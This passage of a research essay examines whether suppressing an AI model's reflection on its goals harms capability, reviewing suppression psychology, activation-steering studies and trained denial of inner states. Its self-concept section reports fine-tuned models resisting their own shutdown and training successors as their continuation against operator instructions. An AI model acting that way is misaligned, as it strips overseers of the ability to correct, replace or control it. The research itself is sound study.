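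*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) adapted the task to real worries. Over three days, 120 adults from 16 countries practised suppressing either events they feared or neutral events, 36 times per event. Only one participant remembered more details of the suppressed events after the training than before. Overall mental health improved more in those who suppressed fears than in those who suppressed neutral events, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). Three months later, participants found the suppressed events no harder to remember than events they had never suppressed, and the two groups no longer differed in overall mental health, though participants with high initial anxiety still showed benefits.

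This is good evidence that people can avoid particular thoughts without harming their mood. We can learn little from it about lost ability, because Mamat and Anderson did not test reasoning or planning. Participants could also do without the thoughts they suppressed. Someone who stops picturing a feared event has probably not lost a conclusion that their work required, whereas the battery agent might need to notice its own drive toward tidy results.

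The strongest sign that suppression impairs other memories comes from Hulbert, Henson and Anderson (2016), in *Inducing amnesia through systemic suppression*. Between rounds of the think/no-think task, participants saw photographs of objects in odd settings, such as a peacock in a parking lot, and imagined how the object had got there. They were 42% less likely to recall the object if they had been suppressing memories just before and after seeing the photograph than if they had been retrieving them, and 45% less likely when tested a day later. The photographs were unrelated to the suppressed words, and participants spent the same amount of time on them in every condition.

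Hulbert and colleagues attribute the loss to the hippocampus, which forms and retrieves memories of events. When people suppress a memory by stopping its retrieval, activity there drops, which apparently disrupts its other functions. The loss grew as people practised suppression, and in a brain-imaging experiment it was larger in people whose hippocampal activity fell further. A very difficult memory task produced no such loss, so effort alone does not explain it.

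The loss also disappeared when people used a different method to avoid the same kind of memory. In one experiment, some participants recalled a substitute, which does not reduce hippocampal activity, and they remembered the photographs normally. This suggests that how much a goal block impairs other thinking depends less on which thought it excludes than on whether it works by suppressing a process that other thoughts need.

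### Recognising a thought in order to avoid it

Blocking a particular thought raises an old puzzle about self-deception. To avoid a thought reliably, a mind must apparently recognise it, which in some sense means already having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two forms of the puzzle. In the static paradox, self-deceivers must believe something as deceivers and disbelieve it as the deceived. In the dynamic paradox, they must carry out a plan to mislead themselves, and the plan can't work if they know about it.

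Some philosophers explain self-deception by dividing the mind. Some divide it over time, as when an official forges diary entries to hide a crime, forgets doing so and later believes them. Others divide it into parts, so that the part that plans the deception is hidden from the part that is misled. Alfred Mele argues that self-deception requires neither a plan to deceive oneself nor contradictory beliefs, since people need only suspect the truth while believing something false. On his account, they deceive themselves when a motive biases how they treat evidence and leads them to a false belief that the evidence doesn't support.

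The dynamic paradox does not arise when a developer trains a goal block, because the developer has the plan and the model need not know of it. It also does not arise when a block forms by accident, since nobody has a plan. A weaker form of the static paradox remains, because some part of the model's computation must respond to the blocked thought or to signs that it is coming, even though the model need not hold contradictory beliefs.

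Mele's account suggests that this response could take little processing. The encyclopedia gives the example of Ellen, a student who insists that she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher wants to discuss her grades, and ignores an email with the subject line "your class performance". The subject line alone fills her with dread, so she can avoid the bad news without reading it. A detector in a model could likewise react to early signs that the model is reflecting on its values, without working out where the reflection would lead.

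Such a detector solves the logical puzzle, but it makes more mistakes because it relies on a signal that takes little computation. Ellen avoids everything that might lead to the unwelcome thought, including the teacher who could help her. Suppose that the battery agent considers stepping back 5,000 times in 1,000 hours, and that only five of these would take it to level 5. A detector that catches all five but also reacts to 1% of the others will stop about 50 useful reconsiderations, or ten for every thought it was meant to stop. To make fewer mistakes, the detector would have to follow the reasoning further, which takes more computation and brings it closer to producing the thought itself.

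Mele also explains why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. They demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would harm them. Someone who loves a certain chocolate may easily believe that it was produced without exploiting farmers, but would check more carefully if he worked for a fair-trade organisation and could lose his credibility. Like Byrnes's contrast between umbrellas and politics, this suggests how a person could be excellent at a job and self-deceived about its purpose.

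### When ignorance pays

So far, avoidance has looked like a defect that may or may not cost much. Economists have shown that it can also be a sensible choice. For a decision-maker with stable preferences, free information never hurts on average, because anyone who learns something useless can ignore it. If a is an action, s the unknown state of the world and u the payoff, then

E[maxₐ u(a, s)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

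The left side is the average payoff to someone who learns the state before acting, and the right side is the best average payoff to someone who acts without learning it. The result assumes that the information does not itself cause distress and that nobody else changes their behaviour because of it.

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) model a decision-maker whose preferences change over time. She gives extra weight to the present and knows that her later selves will do the same. She can consume something pleasant that may do harm in the future, and she can learn about the harm without spending money or effort. They show that she may choose to stop learning and be better off for it.

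A simplified version has three dates. Today a woman decides whether to find out how harmful a cigarette is. Tomorrow she decides whether to smoke it, for 4 units of pleasure. The harm comes later and is equally likely to be 6 or 12 units. Tomorrow she will count future harm at half its size, so she will smoke if the expected harm is below 8. Today she weighs the pleasure and the harm equally, because both lie in the future, so she wants to smoke tomorrow only if the expected harm is below 4.

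If she stays ignorant, she expects smoking to do 9 units of harm, so she doesn't smoke. If she finds out that the harm is 12, she doesn't smoke either. But if she finds out that it is 6, she will smoke, which she counts today as a loss of 2 units. On average, finding out leaves her 1 unit worse off.

An agent with unreflective alignment is in a similar position. If examining its present aims would lead it to abandon them, then the examination is harmful by the standard of those aims. The developer who wants a goal block reasons the same way. The developer corresponds to the woman today, and the model after reflection corresponds to the woman tomorrow.

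The example also shows when ignorance leaves someone worse off. Suppose the harm is either 2 or 16. The average is still 9, so a woman who doesn't know the harm still doesn't smoke. But if she learned that it was 2, she would smoke and gain 2 units, even as she judges it today, so staying ignorant now leaves her 1 unit worse off on average. The value of a goal block likewise depends on what reflection would reveal, which neither the agent nor the developer can be sure of in advance.

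Unlike Ellen, the woman holds no false beliefs, because she knows that the harm is uncertain and that she has chosen not to find out more. Philosophers call this wilful ignorance and distinguish it from self-deception. An agent that knew it had not examined its drives could compensate, for example by asking someone else to check its choices for a pattern. An agent would have no reason to ask if it wrongly believed it had nothing to examine.

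### What carries over to trained networks

Several of the reasons avoidance causes trouble for people have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Someone who suppresses a thought has to keep making an effort, which often takes limited attention away from the task. A standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token whatever the topic, and training could build the avoidance into that computation. People also resist being told what to think. *Taming the white bear*, a study of 108 students, reports that suppression works better when the instructions stress that participants are free to choose. A language model also has no hippocampus, so the memory loss in the photograph experiments may have no equivalent.

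For a language model, the closest match to the white-bear instruction is a prompt that forbids a topic. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that "do not mention X" made X more likely in most of the nine open models it tested. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) found that forbidden concepts could still be read from a model's activations. But a prompt, unlike a trained block, has to name what it forbids. A better human comparison for a trained block would be a taboo that someone absorbed in childhood and no longer notices. The suppression experiments can't show how such a taboo affects ability, since their participants know they are avoiding something and practise for a few days at most.

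The trade-off between false alarms and computation carries over to AI models wherever reflecting on values looks much like ordinary stepping back, because it doesn't depend on what the detector is made of. The difference between shutting down a process and redirecting it may also carry over, but that hypothesis needs to be tested on neural networks.

People who stay competent without examining their goals are also weaker evidence than they seem that an AI could do the same, because people rarely work alone. A colleague asks what a project is for, a reviewer rejects its premise, or a friend points out that someone has been unhappy in a job for years. Other people thus do some of the reflection that the person neglects. An agent that works alone for 1,000 hours has no such help unless its developers or users provide it.

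## How much does a language model lose when its reflection is suppressed?

Researchers can weaken a language model's reflection directly by changing its activations, whereas psychologists can only ask people to suppress a thought. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly to save money, because reasoning models use much of their output to check their own work. The teams suppress this error-checking and test the models mostly on short mathematics problems. None of the experiments stops a model from thinking about its goals, so they apply to goal blocks only by analogy. But they help explain why suppressing reflection lowers performance only slightly in some cases and a lot in others.

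### Subtracting reflection from the activations

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, had open reasoning models solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and split each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines. They counted a step as reflection if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". They then recorded the activations at the first token of every step (a token is a word or part of a word), since this is where the model either starts checking or carries on. If z(s) is the activation for step s at some layer, R the set of reflective steps and N the set of other steps, the reflection direction at that layer is

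d = (1/|R|) Σ z(s) over R − (1/|N|) Σ z(s) over N.

The reflection direction d is the average activation when the model starts to reflect minus the average when it doesn't. While the model solves new problems, the researchers replace its activation z with z + λd, so a negative λ weakens reflection and a positive λ strengthens it. When they did this at every token, accuracy fell sharply once λ was below about −0.2, because each altered token affects all the later ones. Changing the activation only at the first token of each step let them lower λ to −0.96.

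At that strength, the amount of reflective text on GSM8K fell by 85% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and by 76% in one with 7 billion. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 84.3% in the smaller model and from 92.9% to 92.0% in the larger. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family lost less than 0.1 points. The researchers also tried the strong setting on other tasks. This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

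| Task | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | QwQ, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | −3.8 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | +1.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Professional accounting | −6.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| High-school computer science | −7.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Formal logic | −1.6 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

The smallest of these models lost a lot on some tasks, while the other two lost more than a point only once. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to catch, but this can't be the whole explanation. The 14-billion-parameter model got 22% of the accounting questions wrong and still lost nothing, so its checks can't have been catching many mistakes.

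With steering, the text that the researchers had not labelled as reflection also shrank, by 34% to 44% in the two smaller models from the first comparison. Some of this text was probably reflection that the keywords had missed, since they matched only 59% of the points that a stronger model identified as the start of reflection. But the steering may also have removed some ordinary reasoning.

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, tried to prevent this. They point out that reflective and ordinary steps also differ in their content and their position in the text, so the difference between the averages mixes reflection with other things. They start from a similar difference, and remove noise by keeping only the part that lies along the main directions in which the activations vary. Next they remove whatever points along the average activation of all the labelled text, which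 is a crude stand-in for reasoning in general. Finally, they test each layer separately and keep those where the intervention steadily reduces reflection without sending the model into repetitive loops. With d scaled to length 1, the rule at those layers is

h ← h − (1 − α)(d · h)d.

Setting α to 1 leaves the reflection component unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. At α = 0.7, a component of 10 becomes 7 and a component of 0.1 becomes 0.07. The earlier method adds a fixed amount instead. Adding −3 would turn the same components into 7 and −2.9, which disturbs the model even when it is barely reflecting.

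At α = 0.7, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters used 21.8% fewer thinking tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy of about 95% fell by only 0.1 points. The researchers had used 150 of the 500 problems to build the intervention, but the model did equally well on the other 350. On 500 new problems, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than one point. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it fell by 1.5 points. Removing the component entirely lowered accuracy more, by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 3.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

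Hu and colleagues also tested their method without its precautions. When they skipped the step that separates reflection from general reasoning, the model used 43% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond, but its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. Steering every candidate layer reduced accuracy to 66.7%. These are differences of only seven and eight questions, but they are what we would expect if a crude intervention removed useful reasoning along with reflection. A developer who wanted to remove only value-reflection would likewise need to find out what it shares with ordinary planning.

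### Most checks find nothing

If most checks are redundant, it makes sense that removing them does little harm. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the reasoning of four open models on mathematics problems. Reflection often made up about a third of the steps. The paper distinguishes rechecks, which verify a result the model already has, from rethinks, which change its assumptions or strategy. About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. The models also reflected more on MATH-500 than on harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise found more reflection on easier problems, and reports that in most cases fewer than 2% of the reflections after a model's first candidate answer corrected a wrong answer.

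Long and colleagues then trained a small classifier to detect when a model was starting a recheck, and whenever it detected one, they inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. This lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.4, 2.5 and 1.7 points in the three models they tested. In a second version, they inserted the sentence only if at least 80% of the most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. Two models gained about half a point and the third lost 0.9.

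A selective filter can therefore work with almost no loss of capability, but this one relied on 10,000 earlier rechecks, each labeled by whether it had found an error. A developer would probably struggle to collect comparable data for value-reflection, because there is no answer key for whether a thought about goals was useful. The wording of the inserted sentence also mattered. After a weaker sentence, the model often tried to restart the same check, got the same reply and tried again, sometimes repeatedly. An imperfect block on goal reflection could waste computation in the same way.

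An important limit of the experiment is that it deliberately did not suppress rethinks, such as stepping back from a failed approach. *First Try Matters* provides one indirect clue about the effect of losing them. Its method stops the chain of thought at the first candidate answer, which removes any later rethinks as well as rechecks. One 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points with this method, but only 1.4 when just the rechecks were suppressed. Long and colleagues suspect that the lost rethinks explain the difference, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

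Reflection can do harm, because a model may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested reflection prompts on questions that required a model to combine several facts. On medium-difficulty questions, reflection helped when most or all of the model's candidate answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right. On hard questions, it hurt only when every candidate answer was right.

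A simple formula combines these effects. Let p be the probability that a model's draft answer is wrong, c the probability that checking repairs a wrong answer, and b the probability that it spoils a right one. Checking then changes accuracy by

pc − (1 − p)b.

When p is small, even a good checker adds little, and a bad one can easily subtract more than it adds.

### When there is a mistake to find

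Chang, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, in effect set p to 1. They gave two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma3-4B, grade-school problems with worked solutions that contained deliberate errors and ended with a short cue. When the cue was "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Check", Qwen got 40% of the problems right on average and Gemma got 59%. The averages were 30% and 34% with neutral symbols, and 5% and 15% with "Answer", "Result" or "Output".

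The researchers computed steering vectors from the differences between these conditions. Pushing the activations away from reflection generally lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger than the gain from pushing toward it. They concluded that reflection is easier to suppress than to induce.

The gap of 35 to 44 points between the reflective cues and the direct ones probably exaggerates the value of checking. A cue such as "Answer" stops the model from doing any more calculation, not just from checking. The scoring also counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which favours longer responses. The models were also correcting reasoning they had not written, and *ReflectPO* (2026) cites evidence that agents are worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones.

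Even so, the result is compatible with the small losses on ordinary problems. If checking repairs 35% to 44% of wrong answers, and a model's drafts are wrong 5% of the time, then removing the checks should lower accuracy by about two points. Long and colleagues measured a similar drop when they suppressed every recheck. The models and tasks were different, so the close match is partly luck, but the difference in how many errors there were to find explains most of the apparent disagreement.

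A model makes more mistakes on hard problems but is also less able to repair them, so difficulty affects p and c in opposite directions. Yan and colleagues grouped the MATH-500 problems by how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved them. Strong suppression reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 94.8% on easy problems, from 60.0% to 53.2% on medium ones and from 12.5% to 12.3% on hard ones. Reflection apparently helped most on the medium problems, but there were only 41 of them. There may also be a selection effect. Even without steering, problems that were grouped as easy because of lucky answers would tend to score lower on a second test, and problems grouped as hard because of unlucky ones would tend to score higher. This would exaggerate the loss on easy problems and could hide a loss on hard ones.

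Sometimes a model checks its work far too little. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* reports that on arithmetic with altered rules, starting the response with a word such as "Okay" triggered a backtracking style and improved performance by up to 60%. The usual methods give wrong answers on such problems, and careful rechecking can often correct them. A research agent is more likely than a model solving textbook exercises to face problems where the usual methods fail.

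### Removing the words but not the thought

A cruder approach is to ban the words that usually introduce reflection. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) set the probability of about 30 words, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "maybe", to zero. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 63.7% to 66.0% on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained slightly on the two general tests but fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME problems. Banning random words gave lower scores than banning reflective ones, so the gains did not come from disrupting the text in general.

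These gains are weak evidence that reflection is useless, because the models often kept reflecting. In one response without any of the banned words, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and revised its solution. A goal block that banned only certain words could fail in the same way. The researchers also prompted the models to avoid the words, but this sometimes made a forbidden word, such as "wait", more common, as in the white-bear experiments.

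The experiment also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model. With this limit, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 21.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 57.5% in the experiment by Long and colleagues, where its reasoning averaged about 11,000 tokens. Many responses must have hit the limit before reaching an answer, so any change that shortened responses could have raised the score.

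### Longer tasks

Most of the value of checking may not show up on short problems, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task, and checking catches half of these mistakes. Checking then raises the chance of success from 90% to 95% on a 10-step task, and from 13% to 37% on a 200-step task. This assumes the agent can't recover later from a mistake it missed, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

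In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to stepping back. They trained a small agent to return its environment to an earlier state when it stopped making progress, write a short note about what it had learned, and try something else. The agent succeeded on 87.5% of tasks in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can trap a box permanently, compared with 76.6% when it couldn't go back. On three other benchmarks, going back added between 1.3 and 5.3 points. The average gain rose from 1.3 points on short tasks to 7.8 on long ones, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

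Agents without this training gained little from being able to return to an earlier state, and many did slightly worse. When the researchers replaced the notes with the raw record of the abandoned attempt, the agent's success in Minesweeper over three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7%. Going back is therefore much more useful to an agent that can work out why it failed.

Other researchers have removed the reflective parts of complete agents, with varied results:

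- *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) describes a household agent with a critic that supervises its planning and actions. Removing the critic reduced goal completion by 22%, more than removing any other part.
- *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol that saves lessons for later tasks. Without explicit reflections on its past attempts, its success rate fell from 72.9% to 68.7% on web tasks and from 88.5% to 85.6% on software repairs.
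- *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports that an agent lost only about 2 points out of 49 tasks, in a single run, when it no longer verified the results of its actions.

Some of these losses may have little to do with reflection itself, because removing a critic can also reduce the agent's total computation.

### Training on reflections

Researchers have also tested the reverse, giving agents more reflection to learn from. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with expert demonstrations. At each step, a model proposed alternative actions, which the researchers carried out to see what happened. The model then used the outcomes to explain why the expert's action was better. For example, it might write that a red shirt matched the requested colour but exceeded the budget. The researchers trained the model on these explanations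 and the expert's actions.

In a travel-planning task with many constraints, three small models succeeded on 17% to 19% of tasks after learning from the demonstrations alone. Adding the explanations raised this to about 32%. The gains were much smaller on some of the seven other benchmarks, and under 1 point for two of the models on a search task. Some of the travel-planning gain was possible without reflection, since training the models to predict the outcomes of the alternative actions, without any explanations, raised their scores by 5.5 to 8.9 points. A model that learned from explanations written without seeing any outcomes did worse than one that only imitated the experts, with a success rate of 25% rather than 47% on an online shopping task.

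Agents may benefit more from learning to reflect than from being told to. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) trained an agent on examples of successful recovery from errors. The agent solved 17.5% of the tasks on a difficult benchmark, compared with 6.8% for an agent that critiqued its own work only while doing the tasks. Learning to reflect doesn't necessarily lead to more deliberation. In *SRPO* (2026), the agents that had learned from their reflections had the highest success rates and took the fewest steps.

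Experiments on finished models may underestimate what reflection contributes. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reflection rarely changes a model's final answer, but including it in the training data makes the model's first attempts more accurate. Steering a finished model away from reflection removes only the checks it would have made on the current problem, and the model keeps whatever it learned from reflecting in training. A block present during training could also prevent that learning, and might therefore reduce capability more.

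It is unclear whether value-reflection contributes to ability in the same way. The reflections in these studies concern calculations, actions and approaches, which belong to levels 1 to 3 of the planning stack. A model can explain why a shirt is too expensive without reflecting on why it should follow the customer's budget. The mechanisms may also differ. Yan and colleagues found that models tend to start reflecting after steps in which they were uncertain what to write next, and a model can be quite certain of its next step without having examined its goals.

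Researchers could test this more directly by collecting passages in which a model examines its own values, extracting a direction from its activations on those passages, and subtracting that direction while the model works on long tasks. They could then see whether the model still abandons failed approaches at the right time. They would also need to check that the model had stopped examining its values, not just stopped writing about them.

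## Does training a model to deny its inner states damage anything else?

Many language models deny having preferences or inner states when users ask about them, and developers appear to have trained at least some of them to do so. This is the closest existing case to a goal block, because a model that denies having preferences is unlikely to examine whether they conflict. The match is imperfect, since denial concerns what a model reports and a goal block concerns what it thinks about. The most useful evidence therefore comes from studies that examine a model's internals, or that test behavior the training did not target.

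### How common denial is

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured denial in 115 models with a benchmark called DenialBench. In each of 4,595 conversations, the model chose a creative-writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and answered a survey about what the activity had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the opening turns and denied inner experience in 18.0% of the surveys. Thirty-one models made such denials more than a quarter of the time in at least one of these two turns.

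Denial rates clustered by company. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied having inner states 82% to 95% of the time in both turns, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. The denial rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 5% in the opening turn to 85% in the survey. This pattern suggests deliberate training, although DeTure infers this only from the models' answers.

### What happens inside a model that says no

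Researchers cannot easily tell whether a model's denial of an inner state is false unless they can verify that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic creates a verifiable state by injecting a known concept into a model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how this works inside Gemma3-27B, an open model. The researchers made a steering vector for bread, for example, by recording the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. They added this vector to the activations at one layer, at a chosen strength. They told the model that half of the trials contained an injected thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Across 500 concepts at strength 4, the model reported an injection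 in 38% of the trials that had one and in none of the trials that didn't.

The researchers traced these answers to two groups of features, which are activation patterns that respond to particular kinds of input. "Gate" features in the later layers push the model toward answering no. They are most active when there is no injection, so "no" is the default answer. "Evidence carrier" features, most common just after the injected layer, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones, but they all suppress the same few gates. Once they have suppressed the gates enough, the model can answer yes.

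Direct interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the main gates to the activity they show without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. The researchers also began some of the model's answers with a claim to have noticed an injected thought, then let the model name the concept. It named the right one 57.7% of the time normally and 46.2% with the gates reset. So the gates strongly affect whether the model reports an injection, but most of the information about the concept bypasses them.

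For example, the model never detected the concept "irony", and in one trial it answered no while comparing itself to "a character in a philosophical joke".

Before any training as an assistant, the model couldn't do this task. It claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In experiments on another model, whose training stages are all public, the change happened during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Later training therefore seems to have produced both the ability to detect an injection and much of the reluctance to report one.

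### Removing the denial

The researchers suspected that some of this reluctance came from refusal training, which teaches models to turn down harmful requests. Refusals depend heavily on a single direction in the activations, which can be found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, by varying amounts, while removing a random direction mostly didn't help. The gates still worked without the refusal direction, so refusal training and the gates affect the answer separately.

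Whether this is an improvement depends on how often there is something to detect. If half of the trials contain an injection, removing the refusal direction raises the share of correct answers from 55% to 78%. If only one in 100 does, about 92% of the model's positive reports after the removal will be false. A strong tendency to answer no is therefore reasonable for a model that rarely has anything unusual to report.

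The refusal direction affects much more than self-description, so an experiment with fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) gives cleaner evidence. The researchers fine-tuned five models on about 1,000 pairs of answers in which the better answer affirmed having thoughts or feelings and the worse one denied it. In a second version, the better answer claimed only to have something that plays the same role as a feeling. At strength 2, the first version improved detection in four of the models and the second in all five. False positives stayed near zero.

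Training on an emotional style alone produced many false positives, and training on tentative language had no effect. The improvement therefore came from the model no longer denying its inner states rather than from a more introspective tone.

These models seem to keep the ability to report on their inner states even after they are trained to deny them. If so, the training would mainly harm self-monitoring, since a model that could report something unusual answers no when asked. Reasoning could be unaffected, because solving an equation or planning an experiment doesn't obviously require such a report. This is an inference from the mechanism, as the researchers did not compare the models' reasoning with and without the denial.

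Even the loss of self-monitoring may be small for the most important problems here. Evidence carriers respond to a sudden disturbance in the model's normal activity. If the battery agent has a learned drive toward tidy results, that drive is part of its normal activity, so a circuit of this kind might never detect it, even in a model that freely reports its inner states.

### Does denial spread to other self-reports?

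DeTure argues that a model trained to misreport its preferences will also become less reliable about its intentions, its abilities and the reasons for its answers. This remains a hypothesis. The argument relies on studies of other subjects, such as one in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly elsewhere. DeTure proposes two tests but does not run them. One would check whether models that deny more also give less faithful accounts of their reasoning. The other would fine-tune models to deny their inner states, or to stop denying them, and then ask for unrelated self-reports.

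DenialBench shows that models that denied having preferences in the opening turn were far more likely to deny experience in the survey (52% to 63%, compared with 10% to 16%). But these figures combine all the models, and some of them deny almost everything, so the correlation could just reflect which model was answering. DeTure also has no independent measure of whether the denials are false. The claim that denial affects only vocabulary is doubtful too, because models that denied having preferences chose prompts about consciousness much less often than the others (31% versus 53%).

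The fine-tuning experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes close to DeTure's second test. The training answers were about thoughts and feelings in general, while the test was about injected concepts. Training the model to affirm thoughts and feelings improved its reports of injected concepts, so it is plausible that training a model to deny feelings also suppresses other reports about its internal state.

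A further experiment makes it less likely that there is one general capacity for honest self-report. The researchers trained a single vector, which they added to the activations throughout, to make Gemma report injections correctly. Detection of new concepts rose by 75 percentage points without any false positives. But Gemma's written reasoning became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer. The rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of exam questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. The model also detected 16% of passages that someone else had written in its name, down from 36%. Its ability to detect false statements and its resistance to attempts to bypass its safety training barely changed.

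The researchers attribute the damage to the style of the training examples, which were short and confident. On the tests where the model did worse, its answers shrank by about half, which left less room to mention a hint. Trained denials are often short and confident too. A developer who wants to block only the model's reflection on its goals should therefore consider the style of the training answers as well as their subject.

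### Changing what "I" refers to

Training a model on statements about itself can also influence its decisions. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on different accounts of what "I" refers to: the model's parameters, the running process, the model family, its objective or its preferences. Each account had 1,200 questions and answers. The set for the parameters account, for example, included a statement that the model is its parameters and ends when they no longer exist anywhere. They filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

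They then described proposals to end one of these things and asked the model to approve or decline. The proposals ruled out any difference in task performance. Another scenario would shut the model down and give its work to a replacement, which was either identical or unrelated. These are averages over the five models:

| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting its end, in percentage points | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
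|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Objective | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |
| No such training | – | 47% | 58% |

The models had learned only definitions of what they were, yet they became more protective of the attribute they identified with. They also applied the definitions sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that identified with its parameters usually accepted being shut down if an identical copy would continue, while one that identified with its running process did not. The increase in protectiveness was fairly specific, because resistance to losing the other attributes fell in 14 of 20 comparisons.

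This training also affected how models built a successor. Models without it chose a successor that followed the operator's instructions 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family, objective or preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and in most other cases they trained the successor to see itself as their continuation.

Training a model to say "I have no goals of my own" also gives it a description of itself, which may affect more than conversation. Hao and Ho's study can't show whether such training weakens reasoning, because it includes no general test of ability. They had each model write its own reasoning for the training examples, since training with empty reasoning damages the ability to reason. They say the side effects were minimal but report no measurement. They also trained each variant only once, and they used multiple-choice scenarios, so the results concern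 stated choices rather than actions.

The study does contain one sign of a practical problem. Before any of this fine-tuning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused to answer most first-person questions about its own deployment. When the operator asked it to approve or decline an update to its parameters, it reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses. After fine-tuning on the various accounts of "I", it did so in 53% to more than 90% of responses. An agent that behaved like the original model would be unreliable at any job that included decisions about its own software, even if its reasoning were otherwise intact.

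### Does an agent plan better if it can predict its own success?

A broad enough denial could also stop a model from judging its own abilities. The battery agent, for instance, might commit 300 hours to an analysis whose failure it could have predicted. Studies so far suggest that better self-prediction helps an agent choose which tasks to attempt, but there is little evidence that it improves the agent's performance on them.

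In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. A model with probability p of success can expect to earn 2p − 1 dollars by accepting, so it should accept only if p is above one half. A model that believes its chance is 70% when it is 30% expects to gain 40 cents but loses 40 cents on average.

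Every model was overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the poor estimates were the main thing that cost them money. Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, whereas GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet improved mostly by becoming more cautious, as it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

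These models are now old, but some newer agents are also overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success on 77% of tasks but succeeded on 22%.

Training can correct the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state after each action how likely it was to complete the whole task. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the training rewarded

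1 − (c − Y)²,

which is highest on average when c equals the true probability. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this came from the agent learning that it usually failed. But its confidence also became more informative, as the early steps it was most confident about led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%.

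The agent's overall success rate stayed between 19% and 20%. In a second environment, a text adventure, it rose from 15% to 26%, but the training also rewarded success directly, so better self-prediction may not have caused the increase.

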